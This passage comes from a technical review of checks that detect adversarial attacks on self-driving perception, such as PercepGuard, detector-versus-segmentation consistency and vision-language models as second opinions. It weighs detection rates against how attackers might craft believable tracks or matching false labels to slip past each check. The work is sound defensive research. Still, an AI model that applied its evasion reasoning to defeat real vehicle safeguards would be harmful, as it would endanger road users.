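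Attackers evaded PercepGuard more often when they could also falsify speed readings. It caught 97.9% of attacks when the attacker controlled the camera and the relative speed reading, 85.3% when the attacker controlled the camera and the reading of the vehicle's own speed, and 72.7% when the attacker controlled all three. Falsifying the vehicle's own speed helps the attacker more because changes in box size already give some information about relative speed.

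The group also filmed real attacks that displayed patterns or pictures on a screen behind a truck or projected them onto the scene. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attack instances, including every adversarial patch with which an informed attacker fooled the object detector. It missed two in which a picture of a person made the object detector report a person, because both vehicles were moving at only 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

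### Helpers need believable tracks too

PercepGuard tests each object separately, so it doesn't treat a stop sign beside the "boat" as evidence against the "boat" label. Relabelling the stop sign would therefore gain the attacker nothing, and the new label might not fit the sign's track. If the new label were "bird", it might well raise an alarm, because the object would stay at a fixed point beside the road for several seconds. "Person" would probably be safer, since people do stand still, but the box might be the wrong shape. This is inference from the design, since Man's group didn't test plans that also relabel helper objects.

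A phantom helper would need to move plausibly from the moment it appeared. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) gives some evidence that this is difficult, though it studied LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its check uses objects' motion to predict where they should be, then compares the predictions with what the system detects. The prototype detected fake cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%.

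Whether an attack is detected still depends on the target label. Man and colleagues argue that a defence needs only broad categories, because cars, buses and trucks move alike. A check that grouped them would accept a bus relabelled as a car, just as the co-occurrence matrix does. PercepGuard also can't detect hiding attacks, because an object the detector misses has no track.

PercepGuard rarely detected two later attacks in which the track and the label already agree. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts a vehicle's boxes slightly to spoil the prediction of where it will go, without changing its label. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a physical attack on systems that follow a target by camera. PercepGuard detected 2.8% of attacks using a version designed to stay consistent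 over time, which is below PercepGuard's false alarm rate on genuine tracks. Neither attack needs a false label, so they provide little evidence about the boat, but they show that some attackers can produce a normal-looking track.

*VOGUES* (2024) uses finer evidence, an object's parts and how they behave over time. It had an average detection rate of 96.78%, with 3.29% false alarms. Informed attackers needed perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers.

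All these false alarm rates would be high for a working system. As with SCEME's regions, the errors add up across a scene. With ten tracked objects and independent errors, PercepGuard's 5% false alarm rate per track would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per scene.

### Asking a second model about the same picture

A check can also work on a single image if another model analyses it. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which labels each object and marks the pixels it covers. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes have a sufficient IoU, for example above 0.5. The score combines the share of the detector's objects that have a match with the share of the segmentation model's objects that do:

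```
Cdet = M / Ndet        Cseg = M / Nseg

C = 2 · Cdet · Cseg / (Cdet + Cseg) = 2M / (Ndet + Nseg)
```

M is the number of matches, and Ndet and Nseg are the numbers of objects in the two models' outputs. The last form follows by substitution. The check flags an image if C is below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the segmentation model correctly reports a car, a stop sign and a person. If an attack makes the detector report a boat, a stop sign and a person, two objects match, and C is 4/6, or 0.67. If the attack also turns the stop sign into a bird, only the person matches, and C falls to 0.33. This second change gets the image past a co-occurrence check but makes this check more likely to flag it. If an attack instead hides the stop sign from the detector but not from the segmentation model, C is 0.8, so missing objects can also lower the score.

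The researchers tested all 30 pairs of six detectors with five segmentation models on 1,000 images from BDD100K. They attacked one model at a time with a perturbation budget of 16. The ROC-AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and above 0.95 for most.

The best pairs, at 0.999, consisted of similar models, even though perturbations transfer more easily between such models. An attack on one version of Faster R-CNN reduced the mean average precision of a similar segmentation model from 19.8% to 1.5%, but the two models reported different numbers of false objects, with different labels and sizes. Similar models also agreed more closely on clean images, which made their disagreement under attack clearer.

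### One wrong label among many

The attacks in these tests were untargeted and wrecked the model's whole output. The same Faster R-CNN fell from 30.2% to 0.18% mean average precision. A victim-only attack tries to leave every other detection alone, and the score is much less sensitive to that. If both models report the same n objects and the attacker changes one label in the detector's output, then:

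```
C = (n − 1) / n
```

If one of ten objects has a false label, C is 0.9. Clean images averaged 0.91 for one pair of models, so a single false label among ten could easily be mistaken for the models' ordinary disagreement. A stricter rule could flag any two boxes that overlap closely but have different labels, but it would also flag every ordinary mistake of that kind. Chen's group report a "99.9% detection rate" in their conclusion without a false alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how strict the threshold can be.

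They did test an attacker who knew about the check. A joint attack maximised the errors of both models, and an adaptive attack also rewarded similarity between their outputs. These are the results for the pair with the clean average of 0.91:

| Attack | Detector's mean average precision | Segmentation model's mean average precision | Average C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
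| Segmentation model only | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| Both models | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| Both models, with similar outputs | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

The ROC-AUC was still 0.95 when the attacker gave similarity the most weight. This is encouraging for the defender, but making two models fail badly in the same way is an awkward goal. A more natural attack on the car would make both models produce the same list, with "boat" in place of "car" and everything else unchanged. If it worked, C would be as high as on a clean image.

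Cai and colleagues had already used one perturbation to push two detectors towards the same planned list of labels, with moderate success on each. Chen's group didn't try this on a detector and a segmentation model. If it works there too, the advice to choose similar models could backfire, because the attacker might find it easier to make both produce the same false label.

A physical test is closer to the case of a single object. The researchers printed a stop sign optimised to fool only the detector and drove towards it. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, so the check logged an attack.

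### Vision-language models as a second opinion

A vision-language model could in principle check whether an image of the junction contains a boat. It would not be limited to the detector's labels, and it could take the road into account. Nobody seems to have published detection and false alarm rates for a vision-language model that checks a detector's list against the image, though existing results cover parts of the problem.

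*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) gives a language model seven frames of detection data from a self-driving car. In one case study, a stop sign's label changes to a speed limit sign in the fourth frame, and the model identifies the change over time. In another, the label of the car ahead changes to a stop sign, and the model identifies a conflict with the context. Each result comes from a single case, and the first depends on the detector having labeled the sign correctly in the first three frames. If an attacker fooled the detector from the moment the sign came into view, there would be no such change to identify.

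MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, adapted vision-language models to recognise traffic signs, keep a vehicle in its lane and detect other vehicles. Under attack, the models' performance declined by less than 8% on average, compared with 33% to 74% for ordinary networks. The group also explored running such a model alongside the existing system. The second model is a promising source of independent evidence, but a consistency check also needs a rule for when a disagreement between the two should raise an alarm.

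Vision-language models can also reveal an attack without comparing any objects. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how strongly an image responds to a range of general prompts and train a small classifier to recognise unusual patterns. They report strong results on known attacks and substantial performance on attacks not in the training data, and also examine informed attackers. Their method judges the whole image and is meant to protect the vision-language model itself, so it doesn't test whether a detector has mislabelled a car as a boat.

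The second opinion may also be open to attack. *PhysPatch* (2025) reports patches that steer multimodal models used for driving towards outputs the attacker chooses. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a perturbation that makes a multimodal model mistake a tank for an ambulance. The attacker computes the perturbation on the vision encoder, the component that turns the image into numbers for the language model. Many systems use the same public encoders, so an attacker may know this component even if the rest of the system is secret.

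Whether helpers matter would depend on the defender's prompt. If the model is given only the picture and the question "Is there a boat?", the detector's other labels can't influence the answer. If the prompt also includes the detector's full list of labels, a plausible list might make the model more likely to say yes. The errors reported in *When Prompts Override Vision* suggest this could happen, but that study did not test lists from an attacked detector.

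### What the attacker has to make agree

The table compares these checks with the co-occurrence matrix when an attacker relabels the car as a boat. The entries in the third column are inferences, except in the first row.

| Check | What has to agree | Effect of relabelling the stop sign too | Tested against an informed attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence matrix | The labels in one list | Helps if the new label fits | Yes, and planned lists usually passed in the white-box setting |
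| AdvIT | Boxes in successive frames | None if the box stays in place | Yes, but the attacker changed only the current frame |
| PercepGuard | Each label and its object's track | No benefit, and a second label to justify | Yes, with results from 42% to 99% caught |
| Multi-task consistency | A detector and a segmentation model | Hurts unless both models report the new label | Yes, but not with a planned list |
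| Vision-language model checking a detector's list | The list and the model's reading of the image | Depends on the prompt | No published test found |

A defender could combine a co-occurrence check with a second model. If the attacker controls only the detector's output, keeping the stop sign label creates a conflict between labels, and changing it creates another disagreement between the models. To avoid both, the attacker would have to choose a target label that already fits the scene or make both models output the same false list of labels.

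The combination would also raise more false alarms if either check alone could flag an image. With hypothetical false-alarm rates of 3% and 5% and independent errors, it would flag 7.9% of genuine images. Requiring both checks to flag an image would cut this to 0.15%, but the attacker would then need to pass only one check, and could choose the easier one.
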